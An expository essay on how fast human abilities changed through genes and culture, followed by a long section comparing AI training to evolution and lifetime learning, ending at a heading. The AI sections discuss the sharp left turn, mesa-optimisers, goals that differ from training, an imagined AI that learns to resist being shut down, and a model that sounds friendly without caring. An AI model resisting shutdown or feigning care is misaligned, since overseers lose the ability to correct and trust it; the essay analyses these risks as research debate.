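In *Recent acceleration of human adaptive evolution*, Hawks, Wang and colleagues (2007) looked for signs of selection in the DNA of living people. A variant that spreads quickly carries a long stretch of neighbouring DNA with it, because recombination hasn't had time to break it up. They found so many long stretches that selection must have sped up greatly in the last 40,000 years. In a University of Wisconsin announcement of the result, Mattmiller (2007) reported Hawks's estimate that selection in the past 5,000 years was about 100 times faster than in any other period of human evolution.

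Researchers have proposed two causes, both driven by culture. New ways of life exposed people to new foods and diseases, and a growing population produced more mutations. In *How human evolution has been speeding up*, Hawks compares having a hundred times more people to buying a hundred times more lottery tickets.

DNA from skeletons is more direct evidence. Akbari, Perry and colleagues (2026), in *Ancient DNA reveals pervasive directional selection across West Eurasia*, studied 15,836 people who lived in Europe and the Near East over the past 18,000 years, together with 6,438 living people. For each of 9.7 million variants, they asked whether the date at which people lived helps to predict how common the variant was, after allowing for how the people were related. This matters because migration also makes variants more or less common. They found 479 places in the genome where selection had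 almost certainly pushed a variant in one direction. Some of the changes were large:

| Gene | What the variant does today | Share of gene copies | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| *HLA-DQB1* | Raises the risk of coeliac disease | 0% to 20% | Last 4,000 years |
| *ABO* | Gives blood group B | 0% to 10% | Last 6,000 years |
| *CCR5* | Protects against HIV | 2% to 8% | 6,000 to 2,000 years ago |
| *TCHH* | Raises the risk of baldness in men | 50% to 20% | Last 7,000 years |
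| *TYK2* | Raises the risk of tuberculosis | 0% to 9%, then down to 3% | Last 9,000 years |

None of these variants came close to fixation. Akbari and colleagues calculate the selection coefficient over two generations, so their figures must be halved to compare them with the 7%. After halving, the typical advantage is 0.43% and the largest is about 2.2%. At 0.43%, a new variant would take about 6,400 generations, or 186,000 years, to reach fixation in a population of a million.

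*Global patterns of natural selection inferred using ancient DNA* (Colbran, Terhorst and Mathieson, 2026) applied a stricter threshold to DNA from 7,244 people in five regions and found 31 signals of selection. It confirmed that strong selection has rarely driven a gene variant to fixation in recent human evolution. The strongest signals were in genes that affect how people digest milk, break down alcohol and make certain fatty acids, all plausibly linked to farmed food. *Convergent natural selection at both ends of Eurasia* (Barton, Rohland and colleagues) found changes in East Asia that largely paralleled those in the West.

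Genes did change after farming began, but often because culture had changed first. Digesting milk as an adult, for example, gave people no advantage until they kept dairy animals. Whether evolution as a whole sped up is less certain. Hawks thinks the new results confirm that it did. Akbari and colleagues agree that it may have, but think it simpler to suppose that selection often changes direction, as it did for the *TYK2* variant. In that case, many variants would become more common for a while without ever spreading to the whole population.

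### Did selection change how people think?

The strongest selection acted mostly on variants that affect immunity and the blood. Among variants that individually showed clear signs of selection, those linked to mental traits were no more common than expected by chance. But selection can also act on thousands of variants whose effects are too small to detect one by one.

Akbari and colleagues looked for this with polygenic scores, which add up a person's genetic variants, weighted by how strongly each is associated with a trait in people today. The average score for performance on intelligence tests rose by 0.74 standard deviations over 10,000 years, and the score for years of schooling rose by 0.63. The schooling result also held when they used associations from studies in East Asia, where the ancestry patterns that could bias such a test are different.

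These scores do not measure how clever ancient people were. Schooling and intelligence tests didn't exist for most of the period, so selection must have acted on something else. Diet could have been the cause, because the variants overlap heavily with ones that lower the risk of type 2 diabetes. Akbari and colleagues found no matching trend for brain volume. Hawks adds that many variants in a score are only markers that tend to be inherited with the ones that affect the trait, and that this link may have differed in ancient populations. For similar reasons, differences in average scores between living populations are not reliable evidence of genetic differences in ability.

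Even if the scores measured what their names suggest, the effect would be modest. If a score accounts for 10% of the variation in a trait, a rise of 0.74 standard deviations in the score predicts a rise of 0.74 × √0.1, or about 0.23 standard deviations, in the trait. Variants that the score misses could have added to this or offset it. A rise of 0.23 standard deviations would roughly double the share of people more than three standard deviations above the old average. The population also grew more than a hundredfold, which would have greatly increased the number of exceptional people even without genetic change.

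The timing also counts against a genetic explanation. Most of the rise in these scores happened before about 2,000 years ago, and in Iceland the score for schooling fell during the last century. Modern science, industry and mass schooling all came after the trend had faded. Genetic change may have played some part in early farming societies, but it can't explain the fastest growth in human abilities.

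### Learning to read without new genes

In 1821, a Cherokee man named Sequoyah presented a script of 86 characters for his language, each standing for a syllable. Tribal elders put him and his young daughter in separate rooms and had each write messages. According to Smithsonian Magazine, the elders were astonished when the two swapped papers and read each other's messages aloud.

According to Cushman's *Letters and Characters*, the script spread through the Cherokee Nation in three to five years, without print or mass education. Estimates of how many people learned it vary widely. Smithsonian Magazine says one in four had learned it within six months, and Cyca, writing for the History channel, says up to 90% had by the 1830s. Thomas (2008), in *Creating Cherokee Print*, more cautiously estimates that within fourteen years more than half of households had at least one reader, which could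 mean that well under half of the people could read.

Even the lowest figure is enough for the argument. Many people who couldn't read in 1820 could read a few years later, and natural selection can't give an adult a new skill, because it works only by changing who is born.

A syllabic script spread quickly among the Cree of Canada in the 1840s, as one had among the Cherokee. The Cherokee had grown maize for centuries, but the Cree lived mainly by hunting, fishing and trapping, so genetic adaptation to farming probably doesn't explain why both took up reading so quickly. The ancestors of both peoples had also separated from those of the first Near Eastern scribes before anyone farmed. The simplest explanation is that the genes that reading depends on had already evolved for other purposes.

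Brain scans show some of what changes when people learn to read. In 2010, Stanislas Dehaene and colleagues compared 63 adults in Brazil and Portugal. Ten couldn't read, 22 had learned as adults and the rest as children. In the readers, an area on the underside of the left half of the brain responded more strongly to written words, and written sentences activated the areas that process speech. Most of these differences also appeared in those who had learned as adults. The study compared different people instead of following the same ones over time, so other differences in their lives may have contributed.

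Scores on intelligence tests have also risen too fast for genetic change to explain. James Flynn documented this rise, now called the Flynn effect, in 14 countries in 1987. Dutch conscripts gained about 20 points (1.33 standard deviations) between 1952 and 1982, roughly one generation. Under the breeder's equation, with a heritability of 0.5, selection could have produced that gain only if the parents averaged 2.67 standard deviations above their generation's mean, which means only the top 1% would have had children.

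Bernt Bratsberg and Ole Rogeberg found in 2018 that the rise in IQ scores in Norway, and a later fall, also appeared between brothers in the same families. A change in which families had the most children couldn't cause differences between brothers. Learning may not explain all of the rise, known as the Flynn effect, because nutrition and health improved too. Flynn doubted that people had become more intelligent in every sense, and thought they had become more used to the kind of abstract questions on the tests.

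### Why did it take so long?

Cumulative culture is the usual explanation for why nobody invented writing for hundreds of thousands of years, even if people could have learned to read long before farming. Writing is much more useful in a town with taxes and trade than in a small band where everyone knows everyone else, and towns depend on crops, storage and building methods that took many generations to develop.

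Cumulative culture is much older than farming. In 2024, Jonathan Paige and Charles Perreault counted the steps needed to make stone tools from the past 3.3 million years. Until about 1.8 million years ago, the tools took two to four steps. By about 600,000 years ago, some took as many as 18, more than Paige and Perreault thought anyone would work out alone. They concluded that by then people were building on what earlier generations knew, long before our own species appeared. Stone is almost all that survives from this period, so the practice could be older.

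Farming also began independently in several parts of the world, including the Near East, China and the Americas. A single new mutation couldn't have caused this, because it couldn't have spread across the oceans in time. The warmer, steadier climate after the last ice age affected all these places, and people in each of them already knew a great deal about local plants.

### More people, more skills

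The anthropologist Joseph Henrich published a model in 2004 that explains why larger groups should accumulate skills faster. Everyone tries to copy the most skilled person in the group. Most people do worse than that person, but a few do better, by luck or because they improve on the method. The group's average skill changes each generation by

Δz̄ = −α + β(ln N + 0.577)

where α is the average loss in copying, β is how much the results vary, and N is the number of learners. If α is 7 and β is 1, a group of 100 loses about 1.8 units of skill per generation, while a group of 4,000 gains about 1.9. The break-even size is about 620 people.

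Henrich applied the model to Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from Australia more than 10,000 years ago. The Tasmanians, who numbered about 4,000, later stopped making bone tools and catching fish. Henrich argued that their population was too small to keep up such difficult skills, but critics replied that the Tasmanians may have had better uses for their time.

In 2010, Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd compared the fishing equipment of ten island societies in the Pacific. Larger populations generally had more kinds of tool. Malekula, with 1,100 people, had 13, and Hawaii, with 275,000, had 71, though the Trobriand Islands had only 19 with 8,000 people. Krist Vaesen and colleagues argued in 2016 that the evidence for the effect of population size is weak overall, and that hunter-gatherers' tools often depend more on the risks of their environment. I think the model's general point is still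 plausible, but the model doesn't give a reliable population size at which culture starts to develop rapidly.

Farming also let people specialise. If everybody learns the same things, a society can't know more than one person can learn. But farmers with stored grain can feed potters, smiths and scribes, who each learn something different. The society can then know far more than any of its members. Specialists also make better tools, which help produce more food, and that supports more people and more specialists.

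### Learned ways of thinking

Culture may also change how people learn. In *Cognitive gadgets*, the psychologist Heyes (2019) argues that imitation, language and the ability to work out what others are thinking are "gadgets" that children acquire from the people around them. In her view, genes supply only a "starter kit", including memory, self-control, simple learning by association and an interest in faces and voices. She compares the gadgets to reading, which is too recent to be an instinct.

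Her best evidence concerns imitation. In the 1970s, Andrew Meltzoff and Keith Moore reported that newborn babies copy facial expressions, which suggested that the ability to imitate is inborn. In 2016, Virginia Slaughter and colleagues tested 106 babies at four ages between one and nine weeks. The babies appeared to copy only one of nine gestures, sticking out the tongue, which may just be a sign of excitement. Another study found that babies whose mothers often copied their facial expressions became better at copying faces, but not at copying hand movements. We would expect this if babies learn to link how each movement feels with how it looks. A general instinct to imitate, or a general talent inherited from the mother, should have helped with both.

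An ability that is missing at birth isn't necessarily learned, however. Teeth, for example, appear after birth without any teaching. Heyes also reports that toddlers whose mothers talk more about feelings and desires understand them better, but these mothers may pass on other advantages too, including genetic ones. Her case is weaker for language. She points out that computers can learn grammar without built-in rules, but language models learn from far more text than any child hears, so children may still need some inborn help.

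If Heyes is right, the skills people learn from others can speed up further learning. Children who have learned to imitate can pick up other skills by watching, and once they have learned to read, they can learn from people who died long ago.

### Is culture 100,000 times faster than genes?

The AI researcher Quintin Pope (2023), in *Evolution Provides No Evidence For the Sharp Left Turn*, tried to put a number on the difference. In most animals, he argues, what a brain learns is lost at death, and only the slight change in the species' genes remains. Human culture saves part of what each generation learns. His estimate runs as follows:

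1. A brain makes at least two small changes, or updates, per second.
2. In a generation of 20 years, that comes to about 1.2 billion updates, while natural selection makes one.
3. Suppose that culture preserves only one ten-thousandth of what people learn. That still leaves about 120,000 updates per generation.
4. If each is worth at least as much as one update by natural selection, culture advances about 100,000 times faster.

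The last two steps are guesses. Nobody has measured what share of learning survives, and one change in a brain may not be comparable to one generation of selection.

We can redo the estimate in bits. At 10 bits per second, a person takes in 4.2 billion bits in 20 years. If culture preserves one ten-thousandth of that, it adds 420,000 bits per generation. The most generous limit for human evolution is 600 bits per generation, which is 700 times less, and the older limit is one bit. But if culture preserved only one part in ten million, it would add 420 bits per generation, and genetic evolution could in principle match that under the 600-bit limit.

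Written knowledge provides a check that doesn't depend on that guess. The English Wikipedia has roughly 5 billion words, or about 30 billion characters. At one bit per character, that is about 175 million bits for each of the roughly 170 generations since writing began. Much of it is trivia such as football results, but if only a thousandth is useful knowledge, culture still gained 175,000 bits per generation. Pope's figure could be far off, but his conclusion that culture is much faster than genes seems safe for the past few thousand years.

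### Why only humans?

Pope uses this difference in speed to explain why humans pulled so far ahead of other animals. Jan Kulveit (2023), in *We don’t understand what happened with culture enough*, calls this account somewhere between speculative and wrong. Young animals get information from their parents in many ways besides genes, for example by imitating them or growing up behind a dam their parents built. Monkeys have neurons that respond both when they perform an action and when they see another monkey perform it, which could help them imitate. Kulveit asks why, if passing on what brains learn is so valuable, other species made so little use of it.

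Kulveit suggests that the decisive event may have been the start of cultural evolution. Once each useful habit spread, on average, to more than one new person, a cultural search process could begin, and it led to things like fire, language and trade. To show how this differs from Pope's account, he imagines a world in which repeating a particular 128-bit phrase works as a magic spell. Our ancestors might have been able to pass on 128 bits for ages without finding the right ones.

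He also warns against inferring causes from what humans are like now. Chihuahuas are much tamer than wolves, but that doesn't mean their wolf ancestors were unusually tame. Similarly, people have lived with culture for roughly ten thousand generations, so our talent for learning from others may be a result of culture as well as a cause of it.

One reader replied that without language, animals can't pass on much general knowledge, and that culture starts to accumulate only when each generation passes on enough to make up for what is lost at death. Such a threshold could be sharp. Suppose new ideas come from combining old ones, so each generation adds 5% to what it inherits. Knowledge slowly shrinks if 6% is lost, but if only 4% is lost, it grows by about 1% per generation, which multiplies it by more than 50 in 400 generations. A small improvement in memory, language or teaching could therefore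 have a very large effect.

This reply makes Pope's account more plausible but doesn't prove it, because Kulveit's account can also include such a threshold. Neanderthals developed new ways of making tools and used glue made from birch bark, which complicates another reader's claim that their stone tools didn't advance at all in 500,000 years. If that claim were true, it would suggest that Neanderthals never crossed the threshold. There is strong evidence that culture changed faster than genes after farming began, but it doesn't show what first caused culture to develop rapidly.

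### Fast change can still be evolution

The farming argument shows that genes didn't carry the new abilities, but it doesn't rule out that human thought and culture work by variation and selection. Natural selection is slow in humans because they take decades to have children and can pass their genes only to their children. Bacteria evolve much faster. A script can also spread quickly, because a reader can teach anyone. If every reader taught one new person a month, a single reader would become more than 16,000 in 14 months, which is about the size of the Cherokee Nation at the time.

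Scripts also competed with each other. Missionaries had a rival system by the scholar John Pickering, which used one set of letters for many Native American languages, but the Cherokee National Council rejected it. The missionary Samuel Worcester warned his superiors that books in Sequoyah's characters would be read and books in any others would "lie useless". Sequoyah's script spread and Pickering's died out because people preferred Sequoyah's, which is selection in the ordinary sense.

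The origin of Sequoyah's syllabary was less like a mutation, because the way his first attempt failed helped him choose the second. By most accounts, he first tried to make a sign for every word and gave up because there were too many. He then broke words into syllables, which kept the number of signs small, though he couldn't be sure this would work.

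## Does training an AI resemble evolution, a lifetime of learning, or neither?

Human abilities came from natural selection, which shaped the brain, and from learning, which people passed on through culture. AI systems also go through more than one stage, and people predicting how AI will develop often match those stages to the human ones. They disagree about which stages correspond, which leads them to different predictions.

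Training a language model starts with pretraining. Gradient descent adjusts the model's connection strengths, or weights, so that it gets better at predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) in trillions of tokens of human writing. Developers then train it further, often by reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers. Once people use the model, its weights usually stay fixed, but it can still learn from its context, the text it is given. Researchers call this in-context learning. For example, if a user explains the rules of an invented card game, the model can play it for the rest of the conversation.

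| View | Counterpart of natural selection | Counterpart of the genome | Counterpart of a lifetime's learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training is evolution | Training | The trained weights | In-context learning |
| Code is the genome | Engineers' work on the code | The code | Training |
| Neither | None | None | None, because training mostly imitates human writing |

### Training as evolution

The best-known version of the first view comes from Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They define an optimiser as a system that searches through possibilities for ones that score well on a goal represented inside the system. A bottle cap keeps water in but isn't an optimiser, because its designer did the searching. Gradient descent is an optimiser, and so is a person making plans.

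If gradient descent produces a network that itself makes plans, there are two optimisers. Hubinger and colleagues call gradient descent the base optimiser and the network a mesa-optimiser ("mesa" is meant as the opposite of "meta"). In their example, evolution is the base optimiser and the human brain is the mesa-optimiser. The brain counts as an optimiser because people can search for something new, such as a way to build a computer, whereas plants only respond in ways that selection has built in.

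A footnote calls the comparison between training and evolution an "evocative analogy" that probably wouldn't survive close scrutiny. The analogy does show that optimising for one thing can produce a mind that pursues another. But a trained network need not be a mesa-optimiser (a learned model that is itself an optimiser), and ordinary image classifiers generally aren't.

Buckman goes further in *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution*, and argues that training is better understood as evolution than as learning. Training looks odd as a form of learning because it takes far more text than anyone could read, stops when use begins, and can erase one skill while teaching another. None of this is odd for evolution, which drew on the experience of countless ancestors and lost old abilities, such as breathing under water. In-context learning looks much more like human learning, since a few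 examples or an explanation can be enough.

Some evidence suggests that training can create a new learning process inside a network. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy described it in Patel's interview *Andrej Karpathy* (2025). Researchers trained a network on pairs of numbers from many different lines. Given pairs from a new line, such as 1 and 3, 2 and 5, and 4 and 9, the network can work out that 5 goes with 11 without any change in its weights. The researchers found signs of something like gradient descent in the network's internal steps. Karpathy thought language models might do something similar, but said nobody really knows.

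Buckman admits that size is a problem for this view. Llama 3.1 405B, a language model from 2024, has 405 billion weights, which take up 810 gigabytes at the usual two bytes each. That is more than a thousand times the capacity of the human genome. At the start of a conversation, the model also already contains far more knowledge than a newborn has.

Karpathy calls pretraining "crappy evolution", a practical way to reach a good starting point when nobody can rerun evolution itself. The interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel, objected that evolution supplies a way to find knowledge, whereas pretraining supplies the knowledge itself. Karpathy replied that pretraining supplies both. He suspects that the knowledge holds models back because they rely on it too much, and he would like to remove much of it and keep a "cognitive core" that can solve problems.

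But Karpathy's description of a model's memory fits a lifetime of learning better than it fits evolution. He compares the knowledge in the weights to a hazy recollection of something read a year ago, and the context to working memory, which holds what a person is thinking about.

Patel compared how much Llama 3 stores per token in training and in use. The 70-billion-weight version trained on 15 trillion tokens, so it has about 0.07 bits of weights per training token. In use, it stores about 320 kilobytes for each token in its context, or 35 million times as much. This comparison exaggerates the gap in learning, because the model computes much of what it stores in use from its own weights. Llama 3 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so one token can supply at most 17 bits of new information. That is still more than 200 times 0.07 bits, which helps explain why a model answers questions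 about a chapter much better when the chapter is in its context.

### Code as the genome

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes prefers the second view. In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (2021), he uses the example of a program that learns to play Pac-Man. The engineers correspond to evolution, the program's code to the genome, its training to a lifetime of learning, and the trained player to an adult.

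AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI with roughly the full range of human mental abilities. Byrnes defines the evolution analogy for AGI as three claims:

- An automated outer process searches for an inner program.
- The outer process does the real design work, so engineers may have no idea how the inner program works.
- The inner program is the AGI, and it can answer questions without the outer process.

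He expects at least one of these to be false. The second is false if people design the learning method, as he expects, and leave only a few settings to an automated search. The third is false if the AI has to keep learning while it works, as people do when they work out the answer to a hard question within their own lifetimes.

Suppose an economics student has learned that employers hire fewer people when wages rise, and then reads that many studies find no job losses from minimum wages. The student has to develop a more complicated picture of how wages work before going on, and the rest of their thinking depends on that picture. Byrnes argues that a person who couldn't update their knowledge this way would be like an amnesiac, unable even to follow a conversation.

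Training also resembles a lifetime of learning physically. Gradient descent changes the connections that produce a model's answers, just as learning changes the synapses a person thinks with. Selection can change a brain only through genes, which affect how it grows. A model's code is also tiny compared with its weights, much as the genome is tiny compared with a full list of synapses.

The amount of text is harder to explain, because Llama 3's training text contained at least 25,000 times as many words as a person has taken in by age 20. If training is like a lifetime of learning, a released model with fixed weights is like an adult who can no longer form lasting memories. In *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, a supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) compare the language models of 2024 to people with this kind of amnesia.

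### Ghosts and squirrels

Karpathy doubts that animals are a good guide to AI. He told Patel that AI companies are building something more like ghosts, because they train their systems to imitate what people have put on the internet. These systems start differently from any animal, although developers may be able to make them more animal-like over time.

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, also thinks language models are unlike animals, and considers this their main weakness. In Patel's interview *Richard Sutton* (2025), he said that animals try things, see what happens and adjust, whereas language models learn what a person said in a given situation. In his view, they have no real goal, because predicting a word doesn't change anything in the world. Sutton thinks that anyone who understood a squirrel, which learns without schooling, would be most of the way to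 understanding human intelligence.

Patel replied with an example from Joseph Henrich. Nobody could work out alone how to hunt a seal in the Arctic and prepare the meat safely, so people have to imitate their elders and perhaps improve a step or two. Sutton agreed, but called imitation a small addition to learning by trial and error and by prediction.

Sutton may be right about infants, since Heyes's evidence suggests that babies have to learn to imitate. But culture, the small addition, accounts for most of the growth in human abilities since farming began. Squirrels learn from experience all their lives but pass on nothing comparable to writing or engineering. A language model starts with a large share of what people have written down, but without the experience that produced it.

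### Practice, notes and copies

Sutton's description fits pretraining better than the rest of a current model's training. In reinforcement learning, a model might write 16 solutions to a mathematics problem with a known answer. If four are right, training makes the steps in those four more likely. This is trial and error with a goal, like practising a serve, and credit assignment is difficult in the same way when a long solution gets only one score. Sutton accepted that models can have goals in mathematics, but said that the consequences in mathematics can be computed, whereas the physical world has to be learned from experience.

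Models can also do more in use than their fixed weights might suggest. Yudkowsky and Soares note that Llama 3.1 405B has 126 layers with about four steps each, so it can perform only about 500 sequential steps per token. To reason for longer, it has to write down intermediate results and read them back. Newer models do this at length and correct some of their own mistakes.

In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* (2026), an interviewer pointed out that AI assistants now learn in context and keep memories about their users. Sutton answered that "their weights never change". He and Javed, his former student, founded the company Oak Lab to build systems that keep learning from their own experience. They argue that the world is far too complex for any mind to learn in advance, so every mind has to keep adjusting to the part of the world it encounters.

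A model with fixed weights can still learn in the everyday sense. If an assistant saves a note that a client likes short reports, it will write shorter ones next month. But reading about how to ride a bicycle doesn't make anyone good at it, and it isn't clear how many skills a model could gain from notes alone.

Notes that an AI carries from one conversation to the next are like a diary if training resembles a lifetime of learning. If training instead resembles evolution, each conversation is like a short life, and the notes are like an early form of culture, passed from one life to the next.

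Copying a model along with everything it has learned has no good counterpart in biology, because people can't inherit what their parents learned. Sutton expects future developers to copy an experienced system and let it keep learning, instead of paying to train a new one from scratch.

### Could an AI's abilities outrun its training?

In *A central AI alignment problem*, Soares (2022) draws a warning about AI from human history. Natural selection never favored people for their skill at rocket engineering, yet they reached the Moon. Soares expects some AI to make a similar leap, which he calls the "sharp left turn", from the tasks it was trained on to mastery of fields such as physics and bioengineering. The AI wouldn't need to redesign itself, since people pulled ahead of other animals without redesigning their brains.

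Soares also expects alignment to fail at that point, where alignment means that an AI pursues what its developers intended. An AI can learn the same lessons about how to think accurately from many different tasks, so those lessons should carry over to new fields. He sees nothing similar that would pull an AI's goals toward what its developers intended. He imagines a company that trains an AI to let certain characters remove it from video games. The training seems to work, but once the AI understands the world well enough, it sees that being shut down would interfere with its other goals and starts to resist.

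Pope, who estimated that culture is 100,000 times faster than genes, thinks humans leapt ahead because culture began to save some of what people learned, while other animals lose nearly all of what they learn when they die. In Pope's view, this reason doesn't apply to AI, because training would lose what models learn in the same way only if developers trained a model for billions of steps, made one small change to its design, deleted the model and started again.

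AI developers instead put most of their computing power into one large model and tune its design on much smaller ones. OpenAI predicted some aspects of GPT-4's performance from models trained with a thousand to ten thousand times less computation. Pope also cites a training method with an inner and an outer loop, in which the inner loop took 10 to 40 times as much computation as the outer one. Both ratios are far below a billion, and a later study got about the same results as that method with almost none of the inner loop.

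Companies train each new model from scratch, but Pope points out that each one uses much more computation than the last. If each uses ten times as much, all the earlier models together used only a ninth as much as the newest one, so reusing their training would save little.

Pope doesn't rule out sudden progress, since AI could speed up AI research or collect its own data faster than human scientists can. But he expects either process to be less abrupt than the human leap, and thinks researchers can study both in advance with existing systems.

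In a later review, *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* (2025), Byrnes agrees that evolution is a poor model of AI training but thinks Pope leaves out half of the explanation. To make progress, people must pass on ideas, but also recognise the good ones and keep building on them. Mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper will come out knowing more mathematics, although they received no new data, because they can tell which ideas make sense. Byrnes thinks an AI that could do this in every field would go far beyond human knowledge, and that counting its experiments would be a bad way to predict how far.

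When Byrnes wrote this, AI hadn't solved any long-standing open problem in mathematics on its own. By late 2026 it had solved several, and computers had checked the proofs. The proofs show that AI can go well beyond its training text. But they don't settle his question about other fields, because programs can't check a military strategy or a theory of ethics as reliably as they can check a proof.

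In-context learning also weakens Pope's reply. When a conversation ends, a model with fixed weights loses whatever it worked out unless something saves it, which is the same kind of waste that Pope finds in animals. Notes preserve some of what the model learned, and a system that combined the experience of millions of copies in one set of weights could preserve much more. The gain would probably be far less than a billionfold, since companies can already train new models on the best answers of older ones. But Pope's argument that AI has no such wasted learning to recover was about training, and it doesn't automatically cover systems that learn in use.

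### Will AIs want what their training rewarded?

People don't try to maximise their genetic fitness. They eat because they are hungry and have sex because they enjoy it, and they invented contraception. Hubinger and colleagues give the decision not to have children as an example of a mesa-optimiser (a person) departing from the goal of its base optimiser (evolution). In *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, Yudkowsky and Soares likewise expect a sufficiently capable AI to pursue something strange that its makers never intended, with human extinction as a side effect.

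Hubinger and colleagues also use a non-biological example to show how an AI could learn the wrong goal. Suppose an AI is trained to find the door in a maze, and every door in training is red. It may have learned to go to doors or to go to red things, and nobody could tell which from its training record. In a maze with a blue door and a red vase, it might go to the vase.

Pope objects that ancient and modern people are separate training runs in different surroundings, so it isn't surprising that they want different things. A child who grows up with ice cream learns from ice cream, rather than finishing training in the ancient world and meeting it afterward. Nobody in the Stone Age had the idea of genetic fitness, so people couldn't differ in how much they cared about it, and selection couldn't favor those who cared more. But an AI trained on human writing does come across its developers' aims.

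Byrnes accepts much of this, but argues that the worry doesn't depend on the comparison with evolution. He imagines a designer called Ev who created human brains 100,000 years ago. Ev gave them a way to learn and a set of drives, including a taste for sugar and a dislike of pain, so that people would have many descendants. She tested her design in Africa, where people behaved as planned. When she returns in 2025, she finds people drinking cola, playing video games and taking drugs to reduce their appetite. Engineers who write a learning program and choose its rewards are in a similar position, and could be just as surprised by what their AI comes to want. Unlike Ev, they can watch the AI while it learns and step in.

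Others deny that people have departed very far from what evolution selected for. Sotala (2023), in *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target*, argues that selection favoured particular traits, such as hunger and a liking for sweet food, and that people still act on them. Fitness only measured how strongly selection favoured those traits. If developers consistently select an AI for the same behaviour, it should therefore be more likely to keep that behaviour. *Selective breeding as an alternate analogy for gradient descent* similarly compares training to dog breeding, because developers choose both the training text and the rewards.

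Cannell (2023), in *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, points out that human intelligence greatly increased the number of human genes in the world. If intelligent species often turned against their own reproduction, we might expect to find the ruins of earlier ones, but there are none. However, one surviving species is little evidence, and birth rates in most countries have now fallen below the level that keeps a population stable. Yudkowsky and Soares, in *A lot of people want kids*, reply that people want children and families, not copies of their DNA. They think many people would give up their DNA for a longer, healthier life if technology allowed it.

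Yudkowsky and Soares agree with Pope that gradient descent differs greatly from natural selection, but draw the opposite conclusion. Our ancestors did better if others saw them as good friends. Genes that made them really care about their friends were a simple way to achieve this, and a small genome has no room for a complete guide to when betrayal would benefit them. Gradient descent can store a vast number of patterns in a model, so it has less need for such a simple solution. A model can learn to predict what a drunk person will say without getting drunk, and it might similarly learn to sound friendly without caring about anyone.

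The argument is speculative because biologists are still unsure how friendship evolved. It also makes the original analogy less useful, since the more training differs from evolution, the less we can learn about AI from people's neglect of their genetic fitness. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be*, Carlsmith makes a different objection to the book, arguing that strange motives matter less in an AI that isn't built to pursue long-term goals.

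Optimists also argue that goals can carry over to new situations more easily than abilities. Byrnes gives the example that he has no idea how to make a super-plague but is firmly against making one. An AI could likewise learn what people want long before it could do everything they might ask. Byrnes replies that this works only if the AI has really adopted those wishes and keeps them as its understanding and options change.

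### Conclusions that don't depend on the mapping

Some of these conclusions hold whichever view is right. The maze example shows that good behaviour in training doesn't determine what a system will do elsewhere, because more than one goal can fit the same examples. Human learning over a lifetime shows this too. Most people don't want to take cocaine, although it would strongly activate the brain's reward system, so even direct training by rewards doesn't simply produce a desire for reward. This mismatch is a good thing, so a gap between reward and goal isn't always dangerous.

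Training can also produce abilities that nobody designed, as natural selection did with the human brain. For example, language models acquired in-context learning during pretraining, although they were trained only to predict text. Developers therefore have to test a model to find out what it can do, because they can't infer this from its code or training task alone.

The predictions about speed depend much more on the details. A leap like the human one requires a large amount of learning that is lost until something starts to preserve it. Whether this is true of AI depends on how much models learn in use and how much of that later models could keep. The human case also isn't enough to support the prediction that an AI's goals will have almost nothing to do with its training, because people were never taught to pursue genetic fitness, while developers can build their aims directly into the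 training.

Experiments on AI could test some of this without any biological analogy. Pope lists eight methods for aligning language models and eleven recent advances in their capabilities. He suggests picking one of each at random and measuring whether the advance makes the alignment method less effective. Pope expects most of the methods to keep working with ordinary engineering work, while Soares expects them to keep working until a model becomes capable enough to make the leap. Success with today's models would support Pope's view without refuting Soares's.

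## Is evolutionary search a practical way to build AI?

Developers can copy evolution by varying programs and keeping the ones that score best. Natural selection produced human intelligence, so the method can work. But it may require far too much computation, or depend on luck that developers can't count on repeating.

### If evolution did it, can engineers?

The roboticist Hans Moravec argued in 1976 that evolved minds should give us "great confidence that we can achieve the same in short order", just as birds, bats and insects showed that flight was possible before people could fly. The philosopher David Chalmers argued similarly in 2010 that since a blind, mechanical process produced human intelligence, engineers can probably produce it too.

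Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence*, found a gap in this reasoning. Even if intelligence evolved on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life, anyone wondering how easily it evolves would live on a planet where it had evolved. They would see the same thing if it evolved on almost every planet with life. Our own existence therefore doesn't seem to show that intelligence is easy to evolve.

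Philosophers disagree about how to reason in such cases. Shulman and Bostrom explain the dispute with a coin toss. If the coin lands heads, God creates ten people in rooms numbered 1 to 10. If it lands tails, he creates a thousand people in rooms 1 to 1,000. You find yourself in one of the first ten rooms and have to judge how the coin landed.

Under the self-sampling assumption, you reason as if you were picked at random from everyone who exists. After heads, everyone is in the first ten rooms, but after tails only 1% are, so finding yourself in one of those rooms makes heads 100 times as likely as tails. The self-indication assumption adds that your existence favours hypotheses with more people in them. This makes tails 100 times as likely as heads before you look at the room number, so the two effects cancel and the odds are even.

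Moravec's argument is easy to defend under the self-indication assumption. If intelligence evolves easily, it arises on far more planets and far more observers like us exist, so our existence is strong evidence that it does evolve easily. Shulman and Bostrom admit that many people will distrust such a strong conclusion from so little evidence. The assumption also implies that if we give any chance at all to the universe containing infinitely many people like us, we should be certain that it does.

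Without that assumption, the useful evidence comes from things that didn't have to happen for us to exist. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny wormlike animal that lived at least 560 million years ago, so the octopus's large nervous system, good memory and tool use evolved separately from ours. Crows and elephants also became clever independently. The steps from a simple nervous system to a crow's brain are therefore probably not extraordinarily hard. But all these animals inherited neurons from the same ancestor, so neurons could have been a fluke, and the last steps, from a crow's abilities to ours, happened only once.

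### Clues from the timing

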